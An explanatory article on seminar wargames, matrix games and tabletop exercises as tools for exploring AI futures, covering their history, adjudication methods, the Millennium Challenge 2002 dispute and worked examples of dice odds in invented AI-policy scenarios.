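# Seminar wargames and matrix games as sources of AI scenarios

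## What seminar wargames and matrix games are

A seminar wargame is a game played mainly by talking. Teams take the roles of governments, companies or other actors and state their decisions, and an adjudicator tells them what happens as a result. Military staffs and universities have long used such games to think about wars and diplomatic crises. Since the late 2010s a few research groups have used them to think about the future of artificial intelligence, with players representing states, AI companies, the public and sometimes an AI system. One complete playing, from the briefing to the end, is called a run, and its record is a scenario that nobody wrote in advance.

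### One turn of a game

Suppose a run has reached 2029. One team plays the United States government, another the Chinese government, and a third the management of Northgate, an invented American AI company. The American team wants Northgate's newest model for its cyber-defence agency before anyone else gets it. Northgate's players agree, if the government exempts the company from a new licensing law for two years, and the two teams announce the deal. The Chinese team then hands the adjudicator a private note saying it will try to steal the model through one of Northgate's contractors. The adjudicator remembers that Northgate spent nothing on security this turn, puts the chance of success at one half, and rolls a die, and the theft succeeds.

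The adjudicator now describes 2030. The agency has repaired many weaknesses in American networks. Two other companies demand the same exemption, and the licensing law is close to collapse. Only the Chinese team learns that it has a working copy of the model. The next turn begins, and all three teams must decide what to do.

No player intended a failing law and a secretly shared model. The American team wanted better defences and Northgate wanted a lighter burden. The rest resulted from a third team's reaction and one roll of a die. With a different roll, play would have continued from a different situation in 2030.

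Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what results from players' actions, and in the example it turned the note into a stolen model. The adjudicator is the person or group in charge of this, called the white cell in military games when it is a group, and may rely on judgement, fixed rules or dice. In small games the same person is often the facilitator, who briefs the players and keeps time. An inject is an event that no player caused, such as an earthquake at a chip factory announced by the organisers. Some AI games also have a technology tree, a fixed chart of which AI advances must come before which others. An end condition stops the game or decides who has won or lost. The course of events and the end state together form the played outcome. The debrief follows, in which the American team would hear about the theft and Northgate's players could dispute the odds. *Exploring AI Futures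 Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) treats the debrief as essential because it lets participants challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

Tabletop exercises and matrix games are closely related to seminar wargames and share most of this vocabulary. A tabletop exercise is a discussion lasting a few hours in which participants play roles and respond to an unfolding situation. In a matrix game, a player states an action, its intended result and reasons why it should work. Other players give counter-reasons, and dice or judgement decides the outcome. Under matrix rules, the American team would have had to argue for its exemption, perhaps on the ground that Congress fears falling behind in cyber defence. Another player might have answered that an election is near and the exemption is unpopular. Mathematicians use "matrix game" for something largely unrelated,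 a contest between two players whose payoffs fill a table of numbers.

### How a game differs from other ways of making scenarios

The writer of a scenario controls both sides of every conflict in it, and can choose the ending first and then arrange the steps that lead there. A recent example is Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026), a Canadian government report containing four scenarios, which the foreword explicitly presents as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. Written scenarios can be careful and useful, but they contain only what their writers thought of. The strategist Thomas Schelling, quoted in the Harvard Political Review on wargames, observed that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. A game partly overcomes this limit because opponents make moves that a lone writer would have missed, though it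 is still limited to what its players can think of.

In a wargame, players speak for the actors in a scenario. A workshop where participants only discuss those actors is not a wargame, however many people attend. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes one such workshop, a full-day event on AI and national security held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives received a background paper in advance with five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that nobody can control. Groups then discussed what each future would mean, listed its risks and proposed policies.

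The difference shows in two of the discussions. The group that considered a superintelligence under sole Chinese control named no benefits, and one contributor called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. In a seminar wargame, somebody would have had to play China, want that outcome and explain why. The group on American control raised the possibility that the country in charge might pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and carry on in secret. That would make a good move in a game, but nobody had to try it, and no rival team had to decide whether to believe the pretence.

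Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, made much the same distinction when the method was new. He had run political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he granted that a conference also lets several minds work together. But he argued that role-play adds two things that neither solitary thought nor cooperative discussion can supply: exposure to the will of an opponent who acts on very different assumptions, and a chain of events that can run beyond the limits the organisers set at the start.

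A game-theory model has players and strategies too, but usually no one plays it. The analyst lists the players, gives each player *i* a set of possible strategies, and writes a payoff function *u*ᵢ that assigns a value to every combination of everyone's strategies. The next step is often to look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination *s*\* such that

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ\*)

for every player *i* and every alternative strategy *s*ᵢ, where *s*₋ᵢ\* stands for what all the others do. In words, nobody gains by changing course alone. The analyst can prove things about such a model, which nobody can do with a seminar wargame. The price is that every option must be on the list beforehand. The trade of early access for a legal exemption was on no list; two teams invented it while bargaining.

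A computer simulation also needs its rules in advance, and it calculates each state of the world from the previous one without human decisions. An analyst can therefore run it thousands of times and change one number at a time. Human play is far slower. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024), writing about the best-known AI role-play, had 43 games to draw on from 2020 to 2024.

Some designs fall between these types. Bloomfield describes a game that Harold Guetzkow built at Northwestern University to test theories of international relations. People played the nations, but the nations were imaginary, resources were numerical units, and moves were stylised. Guetzkow took care that no real country was recognisable, so that players would not simply act out their ideas of how, say, the Soviet Union behaves.

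### Where political gaming came from

The military ancestor of seminar wargames and matrix games is the Prussian *Kriegsspiel*, or war game, in which officers fought battles on a map. Avin and colleagues place its development in the late 18th century, though the rule book that the Prussian army adopted dates from 1824. These games dealt with troops and territory, and the 19th-century versions used elaborate rules to determine outcomes. Politics became part of the games later. Bloomfield, drawing on other people's research, reports that from the early 1930s the German armed forces' academy held large yearly games in which officers played alongside politicians, businessmen and propaganda ministry officials. One game examined how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations. In the summer of 1941 a Japanese institute gamed the coming attack on the United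 States and, by his account, anticipated some later American proposals with great accuracy.

Today's AI games owe most to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. In the mid-1950s two of its divisions built competing games, both called the Cold War Game. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study based on RAND's archives, compares them.

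The mathematicians' version lasted two weeks and had its players jointly manage nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. Players could trade, make alliances, organise sabotage and go to war, and the rules converted each act into numbers. A first hydrogen-bomb attack, for instance, reduced the target's capital by half and its population and forces by 30 per cent each. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to inform the design of the model but not the play. He compared the human player to an analogue computer that receives stimuli and returns decisions.

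RAND's social scientists thought this ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues responded with a game that relied on players' knowledge of the history, politics and culture of the countries they represented. In RAND's political games, as Bloomfield describes them, teams submitted moves in writing, and a team of umpires ruled on whether each move was plausible before it took effect. A separate "nature" team, an early source of injects, introduced new facts and started crises elsewhere in the world.

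In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, an artificial Middle East, then occupied them both. The final round also ended in atomic war. The social scientists' game never went nuclear. One participant recalled a crushing sense of responsibility that made players very cautious, including some who had publicly called for bolder policies. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the contrast to the realism of the second game, which engaged the players' emotions as the first did not. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The mathematicians' motives are uncertain, as the study notes, and the games differed in much besides realism. In the mathematicians' version, for example, players could look at each other's boards. The contrast is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to learn about the future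 from a game, because the same organisation gamed the same subject in the same few years and got opposite results from two designs.

The social scientists' design was the one that spread, reaching MIT, the State Department and several universities. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) summarized five years of work on it. They saw three uses for the method: education, finding questions for further research, and trying out a strategy before it is used in the real world.

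The step to AI came in 2017, when Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about AI futures while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". Avin then developed his own game. For the first two years players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the result depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. By early 2020 he and his colleagues had tried the game at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants, and had begun to add fixed roles, dice and a technology tree.

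### When role-play suits a problem

Games cost time and expert attention, so it matters which problems deserve one. Avin and colleagues take their answer from Edward Parson, who argued in 1996 that role-play fits situations where the stakes justify a large effort to understand the decisions, and where complexity limits the usefulness of standard decision procedures. Parson gave three conditions:

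- key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents;
- the choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known;
- large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.

They also add two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. When only small changes are likely, a forecaster can extrapolate from past cases and doesn't need a game. Conflict matters because opposition pushes players towards ideas they would not otherwise have had.

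AI strategy seems to meet most of these conditions easily. No single government or company decides how AI develops, and their interests conflict. The list of options is also open. Even after Avin's team built a system of research moves into the game, some players went around it by founding new organisations or proposing new products. Avin and colleagues think it isn't even settled which organisations will matter.

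Two of the conditions deserve more suspicion. Whether AI will bring large changes soon is disputed, and a game's designers can build in an answer. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, partly to make play more dramatic, and they tell players so in every debrief. Under Parson's third condition, a problem may call for a game because many complex organisations are involved, but the game will then represent each of them with only a couple of people. In one version of Avin and colleagues' game, two people played the whole American government and two played Alphabet, Google's parent company. More generally, the conditions identify problems that other methods handle badly, but separate evidence is needed that games handle them well.

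### The AI games now in use

Avin's project became *Intelligence Rising*, a game that usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. They act as leaders of states and technology firms on a course that may lead to radically transformative AI, the game's name for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which someone plays the AI. RAND's Day After exercises put participants into a crisis that the organisers have written beforehand. Matrix games need the least apparatus, since players' arguments replace much of what rules decide in other games, and organisers can apply the format to AI as easily as to a border war.

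These formats differ most in how much the designers settle before play, which has long been disputed. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) sets out the complaints on each side. Critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them and they yield no tangible research results. Rigid games normally leave no room to explore a branch that the designers did not include. So for any AI game one has to ask which possibilities its rules highlight and which they hide, since a technology tree or a fixed list of roles can determine much of the story before the first move.

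The other question is what the record of a run can show. *Beyond the Black Box* (1987), a thesis on strategic war gaming, treats wargames as sources of "synthetic history", which readers should interpret with a historian's methods. Like a historical episode, a run happens once and has many causes, but its record concerns people playing officeholders rather than real ones. Bloomfield thought it the "ultimate temerity" to suppose that gaming could predict the future. A more modest hope is that a run shows an outcome to be plausible, meaning that it could happen by steps that informed people find credible, even if it is not probable. Whether a run shows even that depends on who played, who ruled on the moves, and how many other endings the same game could have produced.

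## How the outcome of a move is decided

In the Northgate game the adjudicator gave the Chinese team's theft an even chance and rolled a die. Another adjudicator might have said one in ten, looked the answer up in a table, or asked the players. The Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the British military's introduction to the subject, treats adjudication as the most important way in which wargames differ, and describes four kinds:

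- In rigid adjudication, rules and data written beforehand determine the result.
- In free adjudication, the adjudicators decide from their professional judgement and experience.
- In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the adjudicator may change or overrule.
- In consensual adjudication, the players and adjudicators settle the result by collective opinion.

*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the American defence research centre CSIAC, treats the role of chance as separate from whether a game is rigid or free, so either kind may use dice or do without them.

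### One theft, four rulings

Suppose the Chinese team writes in its note that it will bribe an employee of a Northgate contractor to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. This is an ordinary move in AI games. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in the games they ran.

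In a rigid game, the designers wrote a table before anyone sat down. An invented one might give these results for the roll of a single die:

| Attacker's cyber rating minus target's security rating | Weights copied | Nothing happens | Thief caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 6 | 4–5 | 1–3 |
| 1 or 2 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| 3 or more | 4–6 | 2–3 | 1 |

China's rating is 4. Northgate spent nothing on security, so its rating is 1, and the adjudicator reads the bottom row. The die shows 3, and the log for 2029 records a failed attempt that nobody noticed. The bribe does not affect the result, because the table does not account for contractors.

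A free adjudicator decides by judgment instead of using a table. The one in this game used to work in computer security. She reasons that a contractor's login would get the thief in easily, but that moving such large files out would take days and somebody would see the traffic. She rules that the Chinese team gets most of the weights and that an American agency traces the leak within months. The partial theft goes into the log, and 2030 opens with a diplomatic crisis. A former diplomat might have overlooked the network traffic and asked whether Beijing would approve such an operation during trade talks.

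With semi-rigid rules, the adjudicator uses the table and rolls the same 3. She thinks the table underrates insiders, so she adds one to the roll, and a 4 means the thief copies the weights. The log records a complete theft that nobody has detected.

Consensus works badly for secret moves, because asking the room whether a move would work reveals it to everyone. Suppose the Chinese team bribes someone to steal a model from Northgate. Northgate's players insist that they would have caught the thief, the Chinese team disagrees, and the room settles on a compromise in which the thief gets last year's model. The American players then have to pretend not to know about the theft. The adjudicator could consult only the Chinese team, but that would leave out the people with the best reasons to object.

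The Chinese players made the same decision every time. The procedure for deciding its outcome determined whether 2030 began with a crisis, a hidden rival or neither.

### Rigid and free Kriegsspiel

In the Kriegsspiel that the Prussian army adopted in the 19th century, an umpire moved the troops as the players ordered and used dice and tables to work out the losses. As wargaming became a routine part of officers' education, the Prussians tried to write rigid rules for calculating the result of any engagement (Hanley 2017, *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*).

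With tables, two umpires who get the same dice roll reach the same result, and a losing player can check the sum instead of suspecting favouritism. Better evidence can also improve a table. Between the world wars, according to the *Wargaming Handbook*, the US Navy corrected the rules of its war college's games using live tests of how accurately aircraft hit their targets. But looking everything up is slow, and the rules don't cover moves their writers did not foresee.

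Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 made wargaming popular abroad, and Hanley reports that semi-rigid and free adjudication became more common as it spread. In 1876 the Prussian officer Julius von Verdy du Vernois argued for dropping the tables and dice and letting an experienced umpire decide. Such an umpire could rule quickly on anything the players tried and explain the ruling as a lesson in tactics. But another umpire might have ruled differently, and the players could not check the ruling. *Wargaming Types and Methods* (Mouat 2025), a lecture by a British Army major, still places the two forms on a spectrum from creativity to analytical precision.

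In the Prussian argument, the writers of tables could measure how often muskets and cannon hit, and the free umpires of the 1870s had recently fought in two wars. Designers of AI games lack this kind of data and experience. No one has seen a government steal the weights of a radically transformative AI, so a table of odds for it and an expert's ruling on it are both guesses.

### How rulings go wrong

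Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods become unreliable on new problems for which little experience or data exists. He gives information warfare and regional nuclear conflict as examples, and advanced AI also fits the description. He blames the belief that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are in fact dominant players, and the choice to treat the players' decisions as the game's main output. If three teams each make one move per turn for five turns, each team makes five decisions, while the adjudicator rules on all fifteen. An adjudicator who believes that AI companies can't keep secrets will let most thefts succeed, and the run will then seem to confirm that belief. Knowing the subject well doesn't fully prevent this, because running a game is a separate skill. The *Wargaming Handbook* quotes the designer Peter Perla's warning that experienced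 officers and analysts are not necessarily capable of designing useful wargames.

Tables hide the same guesses behind numbers. Mouat (2025), in slides on dice and risk, puts cyber operations, politics and influence in a category labelled "unmeasurable". The invented table above gives such things exact odds anyway, and small choices in it matter a great deal. Suppose the Chinese team attempts three thefts in a run. On the bottom row each succeeds with probability 1/2, so the chance of at least one success is

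1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8, or about 88 per cent.

Had the designers given Northgate a security rating of 4 instead of 1, each attempt would succeed with probability 1/6, and the chance would be

1 − (5/6)³ = 91/216, or about 42 per cent.

A report that theft "nearly always succeeds" would therefore be repeating a number that the designers chose, so the frequent thefts that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw are better evidence that players want to steal than that real thieves would succeed. Putting the table into software doesn't improve the designers' guess, and it makes the guess harder to find. Staff of the US Naval War College, writing in War on the Rocks, reject the idea that more technology in a wargame necessarily makes its analysis more rigorous.

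The need to keep a session on track can also influence rulings. In the *Wargaming Handbook*, the game controller steers play minute by minute towards the game's objectives and has the final word on routine rulings. Suppose two hours of play remain, the organisers want to discuss regulation, and exposing the theft would start a war in the game's 2030. The controller would have a strong reason to decide that nobody finds out. The *Wargaming Handbook* accepts some of this as moderation, which means pulling results towards the average, but warns that it can push aside important conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. This warning matters more for AI games because many of them exist to explore rare disasters.

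Rank can also decide an outcome. Mouat's list of adjudication methods includes, perhaps as a joke, "Senior Officer Present". The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) recounts a Japanese game before the Battle of Midway in 1942 in which several Japanese carriers sank. The umpires didn't want to offend the officers who had planned the battle, so they cancelled the sinkings. The Americans sank four Japanese carriers in the real battle, although nobody can know whether an honest ruling would have changed the plan. Players can also put pressure on the people running a game. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) describes a game he watched in which a retired three-star officer leading one of the teams redesigned the game during play, because the director lacked the skill and courage to stop him. In AI games the equivalent would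 be a minister, or a well-known researcher whose opinion of what AI can do nobody at the table wants to contradict.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise in which the organisers reversed a result. It cost $250 million, lasted about three weeks and combined computer simulation with live troops, involving about 13,500 people. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it to test new ideas for fighting a quick and decisive war. The scenario was set in 2007, and the enemy was a state resembling Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, called Red. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had said publicly that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

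*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs what happened, drawing on interviews with most of the senior officials. The American side, called Blue, sent an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, using missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, along with speedboats full of explosives. The attack sank 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. Kernan told the white cell to refloat them, and play continued.

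In his report *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the government partly declassified in 2024, Van Riper objects to much more than the refloating. He writes that the controllers officially counted only four ships destroyed, a number they reached by asking how many ships Blue needed to continue. From 29 July the exercise director sent instructions to Red's forces without going through him. The director refused to let him use chemical weapons, saying this did not fit the character he was playing. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find the Red commander, so the controllers gave Blue his location daily until Blue killed him in an operation planned in advance.

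Kernan answered the criticism at a press briefing that September, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. Congress had required live forces as well as simulation, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Faced with real chemical weapons, commanders would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the schedule allowed neither. He also blamed the software for the lost fleet. The live ships had to stay in permitted sea lanes, and the program moved the simulated ships to match them, so a fleet that would normally fight from beyond the horizon sat just off the shore. The staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems because these kept attacking civilian traffic.

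Refloating the fleet was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting for their part and, if the software put the ships where no admiral would, the sinking was a bad ruling too. Part of the case against the sinking was that the simulated defences could not shoot down air-launched missiles. According to Van Riper's report, a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without those missiles' hits and found that this saved only one cruiser. The recalculation doesn't address where the ships were, though, so the sinking is poor evidence about a real battle, as is everything the refloated fleet did afterwards.

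Kernan's case is much weaker for the weeks that followed. He denied that the organisers had preconceived anything, and U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. But Zenko quotes the same report as acknowledging that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which guaranteed a Blue victory. Kernan did tell reporters that only two of his four main concepts were ready to go forward, so the organisers did not simply approve everything they tested, though the faults he described were mostly missing tools and unfinished procedures. A scripted enemy can reveal such faults but can't show whether a plan survives an opponent who is trying to defeat it, which Van Riper had been there to test.

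Participants still learned from the attack, but someone who read only that Blue won would have drawn the opposite lesson. Zenko reports that the Blue commander, B. B. Bell, called it a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson" and later set up at least 20 red teams, groups assigned to attack their own side's plans.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to write down each ruling, with the odds, the reasons and the name of anyone who changed it. The *Wargaming Handbook* calls for results and the reasons for them to be clear and open to scrutiny. When a superior orders a change during play, Downes-Martin advises the director to explain the likely damage, record the source of the change and its effects in the game report, and only then obey. The adjudicator can't explain rulings on secret moves, such as a hidden theft, until the game is over. A record is also of little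 use if nobody reads it or acts on it. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and received no feedback, and the public waited more than 20 years for a censored version.

Organisers can also use several adjudicators. Suppose that each one's estimate of the theft's chance of success contains a shared error *b* and an independent personal error with variance σ². The average of *n* adjudicators then has an expected squared error of

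*b*² + σ²/*n*.

Averaging the estimates of four adjudicators cuts the personal part of the squared error to a quarter, but adding adjudicators does not reduce the shared part, *b*². In AI games the shared part could be large, because organisers tend to recruit people who already think that AI matters a great deal. Rank has less influence if each adjudicator writes down a probability before anyone speaks. If the estimates are 10, 40 and 80 per cent, the disagreement is worth reporting, because an average of 43 would conceal it.

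Challenging a ruling in the debrief can correct the conclusions that players draw, but the turns that followed the ruling still depend on it. If Northgate's players persuade everyone in the last half hour that the theft should have failed, no one knows how the later turns would have gone without it.

To see what would have happened otherwise, the group has to go back to 2029, reverse the ruling and play on from there. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to run most such experiments in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again. Replay can also change an executive's mind. The *Wargaming Handbook* describes a case at FMC, an American arms manufacturer, whose head wanted a merger with part of General Dynamics. The company's wargame favoured a different partner, so he had the team replay it several times with different assumptions, and he gave in when the result stayed the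 same.

Most AI games don't have time to play out every possible ruling. Five disputed rulings with two possible results each make 2⁵ = 32 branches, and at four hours a run, playing them all from the start would take 128 hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accumulated just under 200 hours of play in four years. An organiser can replay only one or two rulings and has to guess which matter most. Replays with the same people are not independent either, because Northgate's players, having lost the model once, will now spend money on security. Bringing in new players avoids that, but then the players have changed as well as the ruling.

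## Matrix games, in which players argue for their moves

In a matrix game, players argue for and against each move. In most seminar wargames, a player who attempts a theft need not explain why it should work, because the adjudicator supplies the reasons or the designers did so when they wrote the table of outcomes. Chris Engle, an American psychiatric social worker and hobby wargamer, invented matrix games in 1988.

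### From cue cards to arguments

Engle wanted a game in which one player could act as a whole country. According to *Engle Matrix Games*, an introduction on a wargaming website, people told him this would need a system built on numbers. He was interested in a nation's culture, beliefs and view of itself, which he thought numbers would not capture. He began with a "matrix" of cue words, inspired by Kant, and added Hegel's idea that argument and counter-argument lead to a synthesis.

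His first article appeared in May 1988 in *The Nugget*, which circulated among members of a British group called Wargame Developments. Bob Cordery, who edited it for a time, tells the early history in *28 years later my small part in early* (2016) and quotes Engle's follow-up article from July 1988. In Engle's method, two players in conflict give opposing accounts of how an event turns out and argue over which is better. If they cannot agree quickly, a referee decides.

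The cue words were printed on cards that helped players put an argument together. A pirate game that Engle ran for children aged nine to thirteen had cards such as Lunge, Wound and Anger. In 1991 Cordery and a colleague, Tim Price, ran a game about the Peninsular War for seven players, with a pack of 54 cards. After running it twice, they concluded that players could do without the cards after a couple of turns. The fixed form of argument (an action, its result and three reasons) was the part that worked. Designers later dropped the cards but kept the name "matrix game".

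The original matrix was a set of words. The method has no table of each side's resources from which the adjudicator reads the result of a move. Money or troops affect a move only if a player cites them as a reason and the others think it is a good one.

Later writers have given the word "matrix" new meanings. In *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context*, the Australian defence scientists Mitchard and Ng (2010) use it for the list of actions open to a role. They used matrix games to study how government agencies work together, and they add that organisers may not prepare a list when there are too many possible actions to write down. Engle (2025), in *What are Social Matrix Games*, now says that the matrix is the picture of the situation in each player's mind, with each piece of information as one cell. The cards fit the early descriptions better,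 so he probably arrived at this explanation afterwards.

The British Army has used matrix games since the mid-1990s, according to an email from Mouat that Mitchard and Ng cite. In *The Utility of Narrative Matrix Games*, Curry (2020) links professional interest in the games to military gamers moving beyond combat to national will, social media, economics and the laws of war, which their traditional models represented badly.

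### How a turn works

Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, gives the fullest instructions, based on games he has run since 1988. He recommends six to eight roles, each with one or more players. A role can be a state, a group of hackers or even an earthquake. Each player gets a brief of no more than a page, written from that role's point of view. For North Korea, Mouat would copy material from North Korea's own website. In games meant for research, players then write their own objectives, at least one of them long-term. One turn goes like this:

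1. The player whose turn it is states one action and a measurable result.
2. The same player gives reasons why it should succeed. The classic form asks for three.
3. The other players give reasons why it might fail, if they can think of any.
4. If nobody has a good objection, the action succeeds. Otherwise the group settles it by dice, a vote or an estimated probability.
5. The facilitator records the result as an established fact, and any player may cite it as a reason later.

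Each role gets only one action per turn, because Mouat wants players to show what matters most to them. Everything else the role does counts as business as usual. Players may make claims about an opponent's affairs, for instance that its soldiers are unhappy because they have not been paid for months. They may not argue that another player's role agrees to something, since they can ask that player between turns. Once a fact is established, nobody can deny that it happened. Mitchard and Ng allow a reversal only if the group also undoes every fact that came after it.

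At the end of each turn, the facilitator asks what else would follow from the events so far and carries the most likely consequences into the next turn. Mouat wants at least six turns, so that players have to face the consequences of their earlier decisions. At half an hour per turn, a game takes three to four hours.

### A strike at the docks

Suppose a matrix game about AI has reached 2029. The six roles are the American, Chinese and Dutch governments, the AI company Northgate, a dockworkers' union and a newspaper. In the previous turn, Northgate's players established that their model can run container cranes without human operators.

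The union's player now argues that dockers in Rotterdam refuse to unload Northgate's servers, so its new European data centre opens six months late. She gives three reasons: the crane system threatens the dockers' jobs, nearly all the equipment comes through Rotterdam, and the public supports the strike. Northgate's players answer that the ships can go to Antwerp. The Dutch player says that a court could ban the strike.

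Mouat describes a scoring rule that he says most recreational matrix games use. A move succeeds if two six-sided dice total 7 or more, with 1 added for each good reason and 1 subtracted for each good objection. The facilitator accepts the union's first two reasons but rejects the third, because nobody has established anything about public opinion. She counts Antwerp as a good objection but thinks a court ban would come too late to matter. That leaves two reasons and one objection, so the player adds 1 to the roll.

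Two dice give a total of *s* in 6 − |*s* − 7| ways out of 36. A net modifier of *m* means that the dice alone must show at least 7 − *m*, and adding up the ways gives the odds:

| Net reasons | Dice must show | Ways out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |
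| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 92% |

The strike has a 72 per cent chance of success. The union's player rolls a 3 and a 2, which makes 6 with the modifier, and the action fails. The group uses the objection about Antwerp to explain the failure. The dockers walk out, but the ships unload in Belgium and the data centre opens on time. Mouat counts this as an advantage of collecting objections, because the group has a possible reason for failure before anyone rolls.

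An action with no arguments for or against it succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias" and defends it by arguing that the player chose the action as the most important thing to do. A group that wants even odds can split the 7s, for example by counting a 7 as a success only when a red die shows more than a green one. Two equal dice never add up to 7, so half the 7s succeed and the chance of success is 18 in 36.

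The facilitator has a lot of influence over these odds. If she had taken the court ban seriously, the strike's chance would have been 58 per cent, and if she had instead accepted the claim about public support, it would have been 83 per cent. Nobody measured how much a good reason should change the odds. The first reason adds 14 percentage points and the third adds 8 because of how the totals of two dice are distributed. The 72 per cent is a score for a debate, so nobody should report it as the probability of a dock strike.

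### Other ways of settling an argument

Mouat used to prefer this dice rule, but for policy and research games he now recommends that the whole group estimate an action's chance of success. All the participants, including those without a role, hold cards marked with probabilities. After the arguments, they each choose a card without discussion, and everyone reveals at once. Mouat uses this method because he thinks groups estimate best when members judge independently and someone then combines their judgements. He takes the most common card or the median, and the action succeeds if the player rolls that number or less on percentage dice.

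If six people judging the strike show 90, 70, 70, 70, 30 and 10 per cent, the most common card and the median are both 70, while the mean is about 57. Mouat chooses the first two because they are quicker to find, and he would ask whoever showed the outlying cards to explain briefly. In a game about AI, the person who showed 10 might be the only one who knows how ports work, so that explanation could be more useful than the roll. Unlike the dice rule, the cards at least record what somebody believes. But the union's player has a reason to show 90 whatever she believes, and Mouat sometimes bars players from judging their own arguments.

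For groups that refuse to use dice, he suggests a vote with three choices: agree, disagree and not sure. The margin affects what happens in the game. If the strike wins narrowly with many people unsure, it has little effect and the public hardly cares. If it wins narrowly with almost nobody unsure, the country is divided, and another player can exploit the backlash in a later turn.

Engle's current version needs no facilitator. Any player may challenge a move, and each challenge requires a roll with even odds, so a move that *n* players challenge succeeds with probability (1/2)ⁿ. If Northgate and the Dutch and American governments all challenge the strike, its chance of success is 1/8. The odds depend on how many players dislike a move enough to challenge it, which may have little to do with how likely the move is. Engle accepts this and regards matrix games as simulations of human imagination,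 which can suggest possibilities but "cannot describe probabilities". Mouat writes that the method's predictive power continually surprises him, but he supports this with research on other kinds of role-play and offers no record of matrix games that came true. On the evidence they give, Engle's more modest view is safer.

### Moves that no designer planned

Cordery describes a move from *Save Gordon!*, a game about the British campaign in the Sudan in the 1880s. A player on the Sudanese side argued that the defeat of an Irish Home Rule Bill had brought down the government in London, and that its successor had ordered a withdrawal. Rules for a march up the Nile would probably not have covered Irish politics, but the umpire took the argument seriously because it was historically possible. The British players defeated it with counter-arguments, but under that game's rules this used up their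 turns, so they could not advance.

An AI game with a fixed list of research projects would also have no way to include a dockworkers' strike, but in a matrix game any player who thought of the strike could introduce it.

Matrix games also record the players' reasons. Mitchard and Ng have each role fill in a turn sheet with its argument and the earlier facts that support it, so that an analyst can trace one event back to another. They think the method is particularly good at bringing out assumptions. For AI games, these reasons may be the most useful output, because an outsider can check them. Port staff could say whether Antwerp could have taken the ships, for example, but nobody can yet check whether the dice gave the right outcome for 2029. Mouat would also record the negotiations between turns and the arguments that a team considered and rejected.

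Roles are easy to add, so the public, newspapers and small states can each have one. Mouat's game about a Dutch election included roles for an Islamist terror group, its Saudi backers, the emergency services and a coalition government. The government had two players with conflicting aims, who had to agree before it could act. Designers could divide Northgate in the same way, between a player who wants to sell the model and one responsible for its safety. The company would then do nothing in any turn when they disagreed.

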